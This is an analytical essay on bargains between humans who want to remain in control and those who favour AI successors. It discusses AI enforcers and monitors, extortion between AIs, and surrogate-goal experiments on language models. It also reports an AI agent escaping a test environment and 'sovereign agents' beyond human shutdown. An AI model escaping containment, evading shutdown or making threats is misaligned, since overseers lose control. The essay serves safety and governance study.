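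Comparative advantage, the economic principle behind Salib and Goldstein's example of the lawyer and her accountant, doesn't guarantee survival either. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* points out that it didn't keep horses out of glue factories once people had cars. A horse could still pull a cart, but its labour was worth less than its upkeep. According to Mohseni, humans might not capture the value of their work even if AIs needed it. If several groups can supply the same labour, they undercut one another until each gets no more than it would have had without a deal. Only a group that controls something AIs can't get elsewhere has leverage, and it might not share the proceeds with everyone else.

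Humans need very little of what successors want, but that alone won't persuade successors to leave it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety writer, argues that asking a superintelligence to spare the sunlight that reaches Earth would be like asking Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion, and Arnault doesn't send strangers $77. This is a good argument against relying on generosity, but a much weaker one against relying on a contract, since Arnault presumably pays $77 bills all the time, and courts can compel him if he refuses.

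In Mohseni's model, an AI that no longer needs humans and cares nothing for them will leave them as well off as they were before AI only if they can threaten to destroy a larger share of its output than they need to stay that well off. If they need 3.1 per cent, they must be able to destroy more than that. If they need only the solar system, which receives about one part in 10^20 of the starlight within reach, the share they threaten can be tiny. But damage that would ruin a small AI economy would hardly affect one a trillion times larger, so the threat weakens as the successors expand.

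Without such a threat, the AI has to care about humans, and Mohseni calculates how much. The paper measures care on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the AI values only human welfare. If the resources humans need are worth 1 unit to the AI's own goal, it must score at least 0.61. If they are worth 100 units, it must score at least 0.99. The exact numbers depend on the choice of units, but the required score approaches 1, or perfect alignment, if the AI can always make more use of the same resources. The required score is much lower for an AI with satiable values. Matthew Barnett, whom Mohseni cites, argues that an AI which doesn't need humans also has less reason to harm them. Mohseni agrees if the AI can get what it wants without taking anything humans have. That may be true of a successor with modest goals, but not of one that wants all the resources it can reach.

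### Growing at the same pace

One way to restrain a stronger party is to keep it from pulling far ahead. In a Forethought essay on early deals, Moorhouse suggests that two powers could agree to grow in proportion and punish each other for small violations. The agreement could be self-enforcing if both sides could see what the other was building, no single violation could be decisive, and both valued future cooperation more than the gain from cheating.

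Arms control has worked partly in this way. Under the SALT and START agreements, Washington and Moscow limited their nuclear forces and checked each other's compliance with satellites and, later, inspections on the ground. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited defences as well, so that each country remained vulnerable to devastating retaliation if it attacked. The United States withdrew in 2002 to build defences that the treaty prohibited. Moorhouse suggests that rivals in AI might similarly keep a way to disable each other's systems. For example, humanists could keep the ability to shut down the successors' launcher, while successors controlled something humans needed.

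The method depends on catching violations early. Suppose both sides agree to double their capacity every year, but one secretly doubles every six months. It will be twice as strong as the other after one year and eight times as strong after three. Violations could be harder to spot in AI than in nuclear arms, because missile silos are large and take years to build, while an AI breakthrough might happen inside an ordinary data centre. Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers who both prefer peace to a duel, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. The threat of later retaliation doesn't deter either of them, because the victim would be dead.

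### Renegotiating in stages

The parties could instead make an agreement that covers only the next 20 years and negotiate again before it ends. This suits gradual changes in power, because each stage puts only a limited amount at risk. But both sides would race to be the stronger one at the next round of talks. If they expected that one side could take everything in the final round, the other might refuse to make the first agreement.

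Besides fixing only broad principles, the parties can keep an agreement useful in an unfamiliar future by giving one of them an option to use later or by naming someone to settle disputes. A strong party with clever lawyers can exploit such terms. Contract and treaty law can also release parties when circumstances change dramatically, as when a wartime blackout makes a rented neon sign useless. Successors could plausibly argue that the arrival of superintelligence was such a change. A treaty between the camps should therefore explicitly rule out AI progress as grounds for leaving it.

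The order in which the sides act matters as much as the wording of the promise. Ukraine gave up the nuclear weapons on its territory in the 1990s in return for security assurances from Russia, among others, and Russia later invaded. Humanists would be in a similar position if they had to allow an irreversible launch before successors did anything in return. They could ask the successors to build the reserve's defences first and hand over control of them.

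### Systems that bind their own side

A commitment device makes a promise impossible to break or leaves whoever breaks it worse off. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) distinguishes soft devices, such as fines, from hard ones, which remove an option, as when a general burns his boats so that his army can't retreat. Some devices take effect only if another party does something first, and others only if everyone consents.

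AI might make much stronger commitment devices possible. Moorhouse describes systems that would control each side's retaliation and respond to a violation even if that side's leaders no longer saw any point in it. The Soviet "Dead Hand" was similar, in that it was meant to launch a nuclear counterattack if the leadership had died. AI systems could match the response to the size of the violation. Each side could also build the terms of the deal into systems able to damage its own economy if it cheated.

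Even a modest system of this kind could work against successors who stood to gain only 3.1 per cent by cheating. But the other side has to know that the system will really act, so it would have to inspect software rather than observe behaviour. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) points out that such a commitment may be credible only to the extent that no human can intervene. People would then have to give up the power to correct a false alarm, which humanists should be especially reluctant to do. The ability to make binding commitments can also make threats credible.

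### A jointly built enforcer

Two governments, or the two camps, could build an independent force to police their deal. Moorhouse imagines an impartial military controlled by AIs that both sides had helped to design. No world police force has been feasible so far, because anyone who captured one strong enough to restrain great powers would become more powerful than any of them. An AI enforcer might resist capture better if its designers could make its motives tamper-proof and easy to check.

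An enforcer could deter the successors from cheating without being strong enough to defeat them. In the even-odds deal, it would only have to make them expect to lose more than they gained by cheating, for example by threatening to destroy 5 per cent of their resources. A weaker enforcer would also be less tempting to seize. But its strength would have to grow with theirs, and it would have to remain loyal to the agreement. Mohseni argues that a binding institution therefore moves the alignment problem to whoever enforces it. If the enforcer is another AI, humans depend on that AI's values.

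This is still progress if a small, specialised enforcer is easier to align than a whole civilisation. Mohseni also considers populations in which AIs that keep more resources spread faster. If honest successors leave humans 3.1 per cent of their resources, cheats will spread unless their expected penalty is at least that large. Monitors who catch half the cheats and confiscate a tenth of their resources impose a sufficient expected penalty of 5 per cent. But if the monitors come from the same population, each new cheat may become a dishonest monitor. With these figures, cheats die out if they start at less than 38 per cent of the population and take over if they start above it. Mohseni recommends choosing monitors from outside the population.

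The two sides could also merge some of their functions, so that neither could manage without the other. Members of the European Union did this with trade policy and, in many cases, currency, partly to make war between them unthinkable. Such an arrangement lasts only as long as each side needs the other. Mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply most of its energy, have lived inside other cells for well over a billion years. But Mohseni notes that one microbe, *Monocercomonoides*, lost its mitochondria after acquiring a chemical pathway that made them unnecessary.

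### One AI for both camps

The camps could avoid having two rival powers by building a single AI that gave weight to both sets of values. *Servant of Many Masters* (2017) makes this case for two nations. If the nations can't agree on what a jointly owned AI should do, they may build separate ones in a race that leaves neither enough time for safety. In the earlier bargaining example, an AI that gave equal weight to the humanists' and successionists' scores would set aside about 3.1 per cent of the resources for humans. Nobody would have to force it to keep a promise, because its own values would lead it to set those resources aside.

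The paper's main result is that when the owners have different beliefs, both expect to do better than under fixed weights if the AI gives more weight over time to whichever of them predicted its observations more accurately. Suppose successionists gave an 80 per cent chance to something the AI then observes, and humanists gave it 20 per cent. If the weights started equal, the AI should now give successionist values four times as much weight as humanist ones. After three such observations the ratio is 64 to 1, and humans would get only 0.3 per cent of the resources, though they would still score 0.75. After five, the ratio is 1,024 to 1 and humans would get nothing. Each side would accept this rule only because it was confident in its own predictions, so humanists should insist on a minimum share that no evidence could reduce.

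A joint AI also has to be safe on the first try, because neither camp would keep an independent force that could correct it. Strict humanists would reject it because it hands control to an AI, but it suits humanists who care mainly about human survival and comfort, and successionists who would consider it a worthy successor.

### What distance does to monitoring and war

All these methods work best while everyone is still in the solar system. News travels no faster than light, so a violation ten light years away would go unseen for ten years, and any response would take at least another ten to arrive. Successors could dismantle a planet like Mercury in about 31 years, so someone watching from 31 light years away would see the work begin at about the time it finished. Repeated checks and small punishments become almost impossible at such distances, and each side can inspect little more than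 the border. The camps would need rules simple enough to last for centuries without negotiation.

Nobody has fought a war between star systems, so what we know about attack and defence comes from physics. Speed favours the attacker because it reduces the defenders' warning. A projectile launched from ten light years away at half the speed of light would arrive ten years after the first light from its launch, but at 99 per cent of the speed of light it would arrive only 37 days after. At the higher speed, a 30-gram probe of Armstrong and Sandberg's design would carry as much energy as about 4 million tonnes of TNT, so a launcher that can send probes to billions of galaxies can also bombard nearby planets.

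Distance also protects anyone who can move. The attacker sees where a target was ten years ago and must predict where it will be when the projectile arrives, about ten years from now. A space habitat that had meanwhile changed its speed by one metre per second would be over 600,000 kilometres from where the attacker expected it. Unless the projectile could steer, it would miss. Earth cannot dodge this way, so humans who stayed there would be much easier to hit than successors in scattered habitats.

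Whether peace is stable depends on how much a side gains by striking first. In Fearon's model, if one side wins 80 per cent of the time when it strikes first and 30 per cent when it strikes second, striking first adds 50 percentage points to its chance of winning. If each side would also lose the equivalent of 20 points by fighting, no division of the resources can satisfy both, because this side needs at least 60 per cent to refrain from attacking and the other needs at least 50. Spreading out reduces the advantage of striking first, since survivors can strike back. Humans living in thousands of habitats around many stars would be safer than the same number on Earth, even if the treaty gave them no more territory.

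## Could bargaining invite threats?

A side that can bind itself to keep a promise can use the same means to bind itself to carry out a threat. Once each side knows what the other would make concessions to prevent, it has a reason to prepare to do it. The earlier calculations of each side's share assumed that neither side would make such preparations.

### What makes something a threat

If successionists offer humanists a galaxy in return for launch rights and the humanists decline, they are no worse off than if they had never received the offer. A threat, however, leaves its target worse off than if the threatener had never existed, whether or not the target gives in.

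An ordinary rival would also meet that test, since humanists would have more space if nobody else wanted any. The post *extortion and trade negotiations* adds the condition that carrying out the threat must leave the threatener worse off than doing nothing, so that their only reason to do the harm is that somebody else minds it.

Suppose a successionist group will release an uncontrolled AI unless humanists give it more territory. The AI might ruin the future for successionists too, so the group would have no reason to release it if there were nobody to pay. The scores might look like this:

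| What happens | Successionist group | Humanists |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody makes a threat | 40 | 60 |
| Humanists give in | 50 | 50 |
| Humanists refuse, and the group carries out its threat | 10 | 0 |

Humanists can make threats too. A humanist power might announce that it will destroy AI minds, or resources the successors need, unless they stop expanding. If it would gain nothing from the destruction, this is extortion. If it believes the expansion endangers humanity and would attack even with no hope of winning concessions, it is starting a war, which may be just as destructive but is not a bargaining tactic. The successors might be unable to tell extortion from war.

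The camps may also disagree about the default. A humanist may think of it as a world without successors, and a successionist as a world in which successors expand freely, so each could sincerely accuse the other of extortion. Agreed retaliation against treaty breakers is easier to distinguish from extortion, because it does not harm a party that keeps its word.

Once somebody has made a threat, the numbers look like those of an ordinary trade. *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that both parties do better by settling than by letting the threat go ahead, so they can bargain over the terms. This can mislead any automated bargaining tool. If the tool took the last row of the table as the default, the Nash solution would divide the 90 points above that default equally, leaving the group with 55 and humanists with 45. The tool would class this deal as a gain for both, even though the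 humanists would have lost a quarter of their 60 points.

### When carried-out threats cancel the gains

In their essay for Forethought, MacAskill and Moorhouse treat threats as a major reason to doubt that moral trade will lead to a very good future. Even a small amount of harm from threats that are carried out can outweigh a large amount of good.

Let *f* be the fraction of all resources that goes into carrying out threats, and suppose each unit used this way does *k* times as much harm as a unit used well does good. If everyone uses the remaining resources well, the total value is

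(1 − *f*) − *kf* = 1 − (1 + *k*)*f*,

which turns negative when *f* is greater than 1 / (1 + *k*).

| Harm per unit, compared with benefit (*k*) | Share of resources at which the total reaches zero |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50 per cent |
| 9 | 10 per cent |
| 99 | 1 per cent |
| 999 | 0.1 per cent |

Some people would choose a high *k* because they think suffering matters more than happiness. Others might accept one because terrible things could take fewer resources to create than wonderful ones. Threateners would also push *k* upward, since they have good reason to look for outcomes that their target hates most and that take the fewest resources to produce.

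Threats would wipe out the gains from a bargain before they made the total negative. In the earlier even-odds example, successionists score 0.97 with a deal and expect 0.5 from fighting. If *k* is 99 and the resources for threats come out of their share, they lose this gain of 0.47 once threats use about 0.5 per cent of all resources.

Satiable values give less protection against threats than one might expect. The humanist in the earlier example is half satisfied by a thousandth of all resources and gets 3.1 per cent. Suppose threats use a thousandth of all resources on things she finds exactly as bad as the same amount of human flourishing is good. If she subtracts the bad from the good before judging how satisfied she is, she still scores about 0.97. But she may count good and bad separately, with the value of good things levelling off, so that extra happy people can't make up for tortured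 ones. If the badness of bad things levels off at the same rate, she loses 0.5 and scores 0.47, slightly less than she expected from fighting. MacAskill and Moorhouse think a mostly great future is unlikely on views that count good and bad separately in this way, if threats use even a small but meaningful share of resources. MacAskill writes in a shorter summary, Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, that unprevented threats could leave the future "worse than nothing".

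A successful threat does no direct damage, but it moves resources to whoever is willing to make threats. If each threat took a sixth of what humanists had left, five of them would reduce 60 points to about 24. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that people with the best values may be the least willing to threaten others, and could lose most of their resources even if nobody carried out a threat. A humanist with a firm rule against killing could not answer a threat to human lives with a threat to AI lives. A successionist who regarded digital minds as her children would be in the same position.

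### Exaggeration and hard-line leaders

Bargaining also rewards people who ask for too much, and overstating their needs is only one way to do it. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) point out in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* that bargainers have a reason to claim they expect the other side to back down, whatever they really expect. If each side insists that it would have won anyway, no division looks like an improvement to both.

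Instead of bluffing, a camp can choose a negotiator who sincerely demands more than the camp itself would accept. Humanists who would be content with 3.1 per cent might prefer a negotiator who refuses anything below half, because successionists could question her for years without finding a bluff. But successionists can do the same. A 2026 research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to prevent conflict between powerful AIs, gives the example of two AIs that each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of some resource before either can check what the other has done, so the demands total 120 per cent. Each AI could promise to back down if the demands clashed, but it might make its demand unconditional for fear that the other would otherwise ask for more.

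A hard-liner who doesn't get her terms leaves the other side with what it would have had without a deal. She wants the territory for its own sake. Humanists who negotiate with her can lose what they would have gained from a deal, while an extortionist can also take what they already had. The difference matters less if failing to agree means war, because two stubborn negotiators can then cause as much destruction as a threat would. It still affects the remedy, since a law can forbid threats but can hardly forbid wanting a lot.

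### Refusing to give in

The simplest protection is never to give in to threats. In the table above, the successionist group gains 10 points if humanists give in and loses 30 if it has to carry out its threat to release the AI. Threatening is worthwhile only if the group thinks humanists will give in more than three times in four, so humanists could deter it even if it thought they might give in. If the group would lose only 1 point by releasing the AI, however, threatening would be worthwhile whenever it thought the chance of surrender was above one in 11. Humanists therefore have to refuse most reliably when the group would lose little by carrying out its threat.

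The policy works only if threateners believe it before they commit themselves. If the group has already made the release automatic, humanists lose all 60 of their points by refusing. Voters facing that loss might replace a leader who refused, so an elected government may find it hard to make the policy believable.

A further objection, from Tobias Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, is that a policy of refusal makes threateners worse off, so they may punish anyone who adopts it in order to discourage others. The punishment would harm something the target really cares about. Baumann also finds it quite difficult to distinguish threats from mutually beneficial trade. A camp that treated every hard bargain as extortion would turn down deals it ought to accept, and a camp that defined extortion narrowly would invite threats worded to fall outside the definition.

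### Laws against threats

The camps could ban threats in their treaty, much as criminal law bans blackmail. They would have to agree on what counts as a threat, detect violations, and give a court or other enforcer enough power to deter them. But a party able to ruin the future may also be able to defy a court. It could also make a threat without stating it. For example, a humanist power could build a weapon useful only against AI minds and leave the successors to infer the threat.

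MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that every party would accept a legal system that reliably prevented such threats, or that it would be stable, so they think the danger could exist even in a society with laws. One likely difficulty is that the party best placed to make threats would give up the most by accepting a ban. It may ask for compensation, and the others would then be compensating it for not threatening them. A ban would probably be most acceptable if the camps adopted it before either knew which of them would be better able to make threats.

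### Giving threateners a harmless target

A different approach is to accept that some threats will happen and try to make them harmless. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed it in unpublished work in 2016, and Baumann later coined the term "surrogate goals".

In Baumann's illustration, Alice wants money but cares even more about staying alive, and Bob might threaten to kill her unless she pays him. She changes her values so that she also cares intensely about preventing anyone from making a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. Bob can now threaten to make the sphere instead. Alice may still pay, because she now dreads the sphere. But if she refuses and Bob carries out this threat, he makes a sphere instead of killing her.

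In the formula above, deflecting every threat to a harmless target lowers *k* to zero, so the value of the future becomes 1 − *f*. If threats used 1 per cent of resources and *k* had been 99, that value would rise from zero to 0.99.

Baumann has AI systems in mind, since few humans can choose to fear a platinum sphere. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tried to give language models a surrogate goal of stopping other people from burning their own money. They wrote 101 scenarios, each pairing an ordinary threat, such as spending $100 on advertisements attacking the user's business, with a threat to burn the same amount. They wanted the model to give in to both threats equally often.

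Simply explaining the idea to the model worked poorly. A three-prompt method did much better. The model first decides whether the scenario contains a surrogate threat, then translates it into the ordinary threat, then responds to the translation without seeing any mention of surrogate goals. Fine-tuning (further training on examples) matched the responses about equally well but had more side effects. The team also wrote 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn without anyone making a threat. In these scenarios, the three-prompt method shifted the model's choices by about 1 to 5 per cent, and fine-tuning shifted them by about 9 per cent.

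These results show that designers can produce the behaviour in simple cases. The experiments used early models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and allowed them only to give in or refuse. A real target might also hide, counterattack or call for help, and it isn't obvious what the matching response to a burning banknote would be. The experiments also didn't test whether a threatener would believe the new goal was real and target it instead.

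Getting threateners to believe that an AI cares about its surrogate goal is a serious difficulty. Baumann notes in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that people often infer what an agent values from what it spends effort on. An AI that never does anything about platinum spheres looks as if it doesn't care about them, but one that works to prevent them wastes resources. Letting outsiders inspect the AI's goals would avoid this dilemma. The threatener may also know, when the target doesn't, that the real harm would take fewer resources to cause than the harmless substitute. The target can make the substitute more tempting to threaten, but this makes the target easier to exploit.

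Humanists would have another problem because so many of them care about the same thing. Baumann describes a family in which each member adopts a different surrogate goal to protect one relative's life. Threatening that life still puts pressure on all of them at once, so it works better than threatening any one surrogate. If a hundred governments each chose their own surrogate for human survival, extortionists would likewise have reason to keep threatening humanity itself. The governments would need to agree on one surrogate. They would also have to let AIs with that goal do the bargaining, which strict humanists might refuse.

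Even with a perfect surrogate goal, Alice still gives up territory about as often as before. Baumann accepts this, and argues that a surrogate goal that made threats less profitable could provoke the same punishment as a policy of refusing to give in.

### Safe Pareto improvements

A surrogate goal is an example of a safe Pareto improvement, a change in how the parties bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off, however they would otherwise have bargained. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) gives the example of two countries that both want an oil-rich desert. Each appoints a negotiator to decide whether to demand it. Normally each country would back its choice with an army, because an unarmed country risks invasion. The table shows what the countries get with and without armies.

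| What the negotiators choose | With armies | Without armies |
|---|---|---|
| Both demand the desert | −3 each | 1 each |
| One demands it, the other refrains | 2 and 0 | 2 and 0 |
| Both refrain | 1 each | 1 each |

The countries publicly instruct their negotiators to leave the armies at home, but to treat a clash of demands as if it were still worth −3. Each instruction applies only if the other country gives the same one. The negotiators then face the same choice as before and should make it the same way, but a clash no longer means war. If each would demand the desert a quarter of the time, they clash once in 16 disputes, and the agreement raises each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1. Neither country has to estimate the chance of a clash or agree on a fair division before signing.

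An agreement about what happens if demands clash would suit two camps that disagree about who would win. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives an example in which two parties bargain over the values of a new AI. One demands a 50 per cent share for its own values, and the other demands 80 per cent and will set off a doomsday device if it doesn't get it. They could agree that if their demands clash, both may still try to take over, but nobody will use the device. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) calls this approach renegotiation. The parties keep their original demands, and their agreed fallback replaces only the wasteful outcome.

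The desert agreement works only if the negotiators treat two games with the same structure alike and each side can see and trust the other's instructions. The agreement must also leave the negotiators' demands unchanged, and the main objection is that it might not. Once a clash is harmless, each country does better by demanding the desert whatever the other does, getting 1 instead of 0 if the other also demands it and 2 instead of 1 if the other doesn't. Each country therefore has a reason to appoint a more aggressive negotiator. If that negotiator later dealt with a third country that had not signed the agreement, a real war could result.

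Economists call this moral hazard, as when insured drivers take less care. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that a party should join only if its participation doesn't change what the others demand. A stricter test would compare those demands with what the others would have demanded if they had known in advance that nobody would join. Researchers haven't settled whether the stricter test is necessary. Either test would be hard to apply to humanists and successionists, because somebody would have to establish what a camp would have demanded in different circumstances.

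The parties also have to choose among many possible safe improvements, and may bargain just as hard over that choice. Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested several kinds of safe improvement on 50,000 randomly generated games of each size. Allowing payments between the players made safe improvements much more common but also tended to make choosing one harder, because payments can move the gains from one player to the other.

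Sauerberg and Oesterheld also suggest involving an outsider. Instead of clashing, the players would pay the outsider as much as they would have lost in the clash, so they would still have a reason to bargain carefully. They would gain by selling the right to that payment in advance. The method needs a buyer who can't influence the players, and it would be hard to find one with no stake in a dispute over the whole reachable universe.

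Well-meant safety rules could block these protections. The Center on Long-Term Risk imagines developers who forbid their AI to change its values without human approval, a rule most humanists would want. If a war between AIs then killed all humans, nobody would be left to approve a surrogate goal that could make later conflicts less destructive. The developers could write an exception in advance, but successionists and humanists would both need assurance that an AI couldn't use it to change anything else.

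### Why so little is public

MacAskill and Moorhouse write that there is very little public work on threats, and that they haven't looked into the subject much themselves despite its importance. Learning about threats can sometimes make them more likely, so researchers are reluctant to share what they find. The Center on Long-Term Risk refers to unpublished results, and plans to keep its test of how well AIs can do this research private for now.

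Published work mostly covers protections, and much of it considers only two parties. Baumann says a good understanding of threats among many parties is "sorely elusive". None of these works estimates *f* or *k* for a future shared by humans and AIs. The researchers' caution is reasonable, but it leaves humanists and successionists with little public evidence for judging how much a bargain would expose them to extortion.

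## Who could agree to such a bargain, and would people accept it?

Neither humanists nor successionists have anyone who could sign a treaty on their behalf. The two camps have no membership lists, elected leaders or territory, and most humanists don't know that they belong to a camp. Even if Derek Shiller and Nina Panickssery worked out a perfect agreement, it would bind only the two of them.

Peace agreements between opponents with incompatible aims usually depend on organisations that can make commitments on behalf of their followers. In Northern Ireland, unionists wanted to stay in the United Kingdom and nationalists wanted a united Ireland. The British and Irish governments and most of Northern Ireland's main parties reached the Good Friday Agreement in 1998, and voters approved it, with 71 per cent in favour in Northern Ireland and 94 per cent in the Republic. A republican splinter group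 still rejected it, and its bomb in Omagh that August killed 29 people. Successionists have no party that could disown a splinter group, and a single group with enough computing power might build a successor even if everyone else had agreed to wait.

### The companies and governments that decide

The power to build AI successors, or to hold them back, lies with a few AI companies and the governments that could stop those companies. On 30 November 2026, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, stated their core belief that AI should give people as much power as possible and leave them in control. They want to keep building smarter AI but limit how capable it becomes "relative to people".

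*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes a plan in which AI companies would agree on a series of capability thresholds, and a company could pass each one only after showing that it had adequate safeguards. Altman and Brockman suggest measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. Altman and Brockman also write that they would rather do without superintelligence than let it cause humanity to lose control of the future, and that every leading company should be willing to promise the same.

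If they mean it, one of the companies best able to build successors has taken the humanists' side before any talks have begun. Successionists would have to persuade it to abandon a promise it is urging its rivals to make too. But the limits are meant to loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. People who enhanced or uploaded themselves would therefore raise the limits on AI, and anyone who shares Peter Thiel's hopes should welcome that.

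Constantin points out that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to one that didn't. The education writer Stephen Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a little harsh, since OpenAI reports that it paused work on its most capable models in September after an AI agent escaped from its test environment. Still, without a specific limit or an inspector, nobody outside the company can tell whether it is keeping its promise.

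On the same day, Dario Amodei called for a "speed limit" on AI development. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Amodei also announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, and would in future wait 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones. So executives at two companies were setting the pace of AI development for everyone. Altman himself seems uneasy about this. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that he worries a handful of companies or people will control AI and leave everyone else without a say.

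Governments have a better claim to sign on humanity's behalf. The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want* reports that Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, want an international body that could slow the most advanced AI development if necessary. Judging by the polling on AI utopias, its members would represent citizens who are nearly all humanists, and nobody would represent successionists, let alone the AI successors themselves.

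Some successors may have no one to represent them. Axios (2026) quotes the policy writer Dean Ball, who foresees "sovereign agents", AI systems whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) are not stored in any one place where a human could shut the system down. Ball expects them to have no human owner in any meaningful sense. A treaty among companies and governments would not bind such agents, and the signatories might be unable to switch them off.

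A grant could happen sooner. Governments that controlled access to space could agree among themselves to reserve distant galaxies for successors, without needing any successionist to sign. Successionists would still have some influence over the terms, because some of them work at AI companies. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever argued in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) that stopping superintelligence would require something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might fail. If they were right, a slowdown would go more smoothly with the willing cooperation of the people who know how to build superintelligence, which a credible promise about the distant future might help to secure.

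### What a small camp is owed

Whether a government should reserve anything for a group this small depends on how it assigns shares. If shares depend on power alone, successionists without an army or a data centre are owed nothing. Dividing the 20 billion or so reachable galaxies equally among about 8 billion people would instead give each person two and a half. If one person in a thousand were a successionist, a figure chosen only for illustration, the group would have a claim to 20 million galaxies and could fill them with successors, much as a religious minority spends its own money on temples.

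On this approach only people have claims, so a group gets no extra territory for holding a strange view or holding it strongly. This also removes an incentive for groups to announce alarming plans for the universe to try to win galaxies. Ord warns that moral trade can reward bad behaviour, for instance if a man who thinks animals don't matter starts eating meat in the hope that someone will pay him to stop.

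Humanists could be much more generous than equality requires and lose little. In the earlier bargaining example, they score 0.999 with 99.9 per cent of all resources and 0.99 with 10 per cent. Giving successionists 90 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent would therefore lower the humanists' score by only 0.009, provided they didn't object to what the successors did with the resources. A loss that small is a weak reason to refuse, though it doesn't mean humanists owe successionists the larger share.

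Some groups should not be free to use their share as they like. For example, nobody should get 20 million galaxies in which to torture people. Many humanists would say the same of successionists, since some of them would accept the death of everyone alive. It seems fairer to judge a group by what it would do with its own share. A galaxy of flourishing artificial minds would harm no human on Earth, even if its founder once wrote that humanity should make way for AI.

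A successionist might object that counting people leaves out the AIs, whom she considers the most important claimants. This objection is reasonable if conscious AIs already exist when the talks begin. If they don't, their number will depend on the deal, so that number can't be used to decide how much each side gets.

### Signing for those who do not exist yet

Nearly all the people and AIs who would live under the agreement do not exist yet. In 1789 Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison that the earth belongs to the living, and calculated from mortality tables that laws and public debts should lapse after 19 years. Madison replied that the dead also leave improvements, and that those who enjoy them may owe something in return. An agreement to divide the universe could not lapse on such a schedule once the first probes had left.

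Countries have permanently given up territory before. Russia sold Alaska to the United States in 1867 for $7.2 million, and few people think Russians born since then were wronged by the sale. The Alaska Native peoples have a much better complaint, because they lived there and neither government asked them. In 1971 Congress settled their land claims with 44 million acres and nearly $1 billion. By the same reasoning, people alive today could give up empty galaxies on behalf of their descendants, but could not sign away the homes or freedom of whoever ended up living there.

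It may be wrong to agree to worse terms on behalf of other beings, even if they would not exist without the deal. In 1982, the philosopher Gregory Kavka imagined a couple who sign a contract to conceive a child and hand it over as a slave. The child's life is worth living, and without the contract the child would not exist. Most of us still think the couple do something terrible. The same objection would apply to a treaty that created digital minds to serve humans, however content those minds were, or to one that kept a breeding population of humans as a curiosity.

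The signatories could reduce the problem by guaranteeing a right to leave. Some children of humanists will be drawn to the successors' way of life, and some artificial minds might prefer a quiet existence near Earth. If both could cross the border, fewer of them would be bound by a choice they never made. This would work as long as the two societies were close enough to reach each other.

### Taboo trade-offs

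Even if someone had the authority to agree to the bargain, the people they represented might find it revolting. Psychologists call a value sacred when people refuse to weigh it against ordinary goods such as money. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000), Philip Tetlock and colleagues studied what happens when someone does. They distinguished taboo trade-offs, which set a sacred value against an ordinary one, from tragic trade-offs, which set two sacred values against each other.

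In one experiment, participants read about a hospital administrator who could save Johnny, a five-year-old boy in need of a liver transplant. In the taboo version, the operation would cost $1 million that the hospital could spend on other needs. In the tragic version, the administrator had to choose between Johnny and another sick child. The researchers also varied which option he chose, and whether he decided quickly and easily or only after long thought. Each participant read one of the eight resulting versions.

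Participants thought better of an administrator who agonised over which of two children to save, but worse of one who took his time choosing between a child and money, even if he saved the child. Those who read the taboo version, with the choice between a child and money, also became more willing to help with an organ-donation campaign. Tetlock's team called this moral cleansing, a way of reaffirming a value after encountering a violation of it.

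Suppose successionists offer a humanist politician's country a thousand galaxies in return for accepting a slightly higher risk of human extinction. If she appoints a commission to study the offer for six months and then rejects it, voters may trust her less than if she had rejected it immediately.

How she describes the choice also matters. Tetlock found in later work that people object less to a decision that puts a price on safety if they hear that the money will save lives elsewhere, which turns a taboo trade-off into a tragic one. A humanist could truthfully describe a settlement with successors as giving up territory to prevent a war that would kill billions. A dishonest negotiator could use the same framing to win support for a terrible deal.

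Some refusals to trade are also less firm than they sound. Jonathan Baron and Sarah Leshner found in 2000 that people who said a value was absolute often allowed exceptions after thinking of counterexamples, or when the harm was very unlikely or very small. Nearly everyone already tolerates some risk to humanity, such as the risk from nuclear weapons, without thinking of this as selling human survival.

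### Money and symbols in a real conflict

*Sacred Bounds on Rational Resolution of Violent Political Conflict* (2007), by Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran, Douglas Medin and Khalil Shikaki, provides the best-known evidence from people in an actual conflict. They surveyed 601 Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students. To identify those who held the issue sacred, they first asked whether a particular concession could ever be permissible, however great the benefit. Nearly half of the settlers ruled out ever giving up part of the Land of Israel, and more than four-fifths of the refugees ruled out ever compromising on the right of Palestinians to return to the homes they had lost.

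Each participant then considered a hypothetical peace deal with two states. The researchers assigned the versions at random.

| Version of the deal | What a settler would consider |
|---|---|
| Plain compromise | Israel gives up nearly all of the West Bank and Gaza |
| With a material benefit | The same, plus money or the promise of a life free from violence |
| With a symbolic concession | The same, but Palestinians also give up the right of return, which is sacred to them |

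Among people who held the issue sacred, those who considered the compromise with a material benefit reported more anger or disgust than those who considered the plain compromise, and they supported or expected more violent opposition. The symbolic concession had the opposite effect, although it brought them no money. Among people who cared about the issue without treating it as sacred, the material benefit softened opposition.

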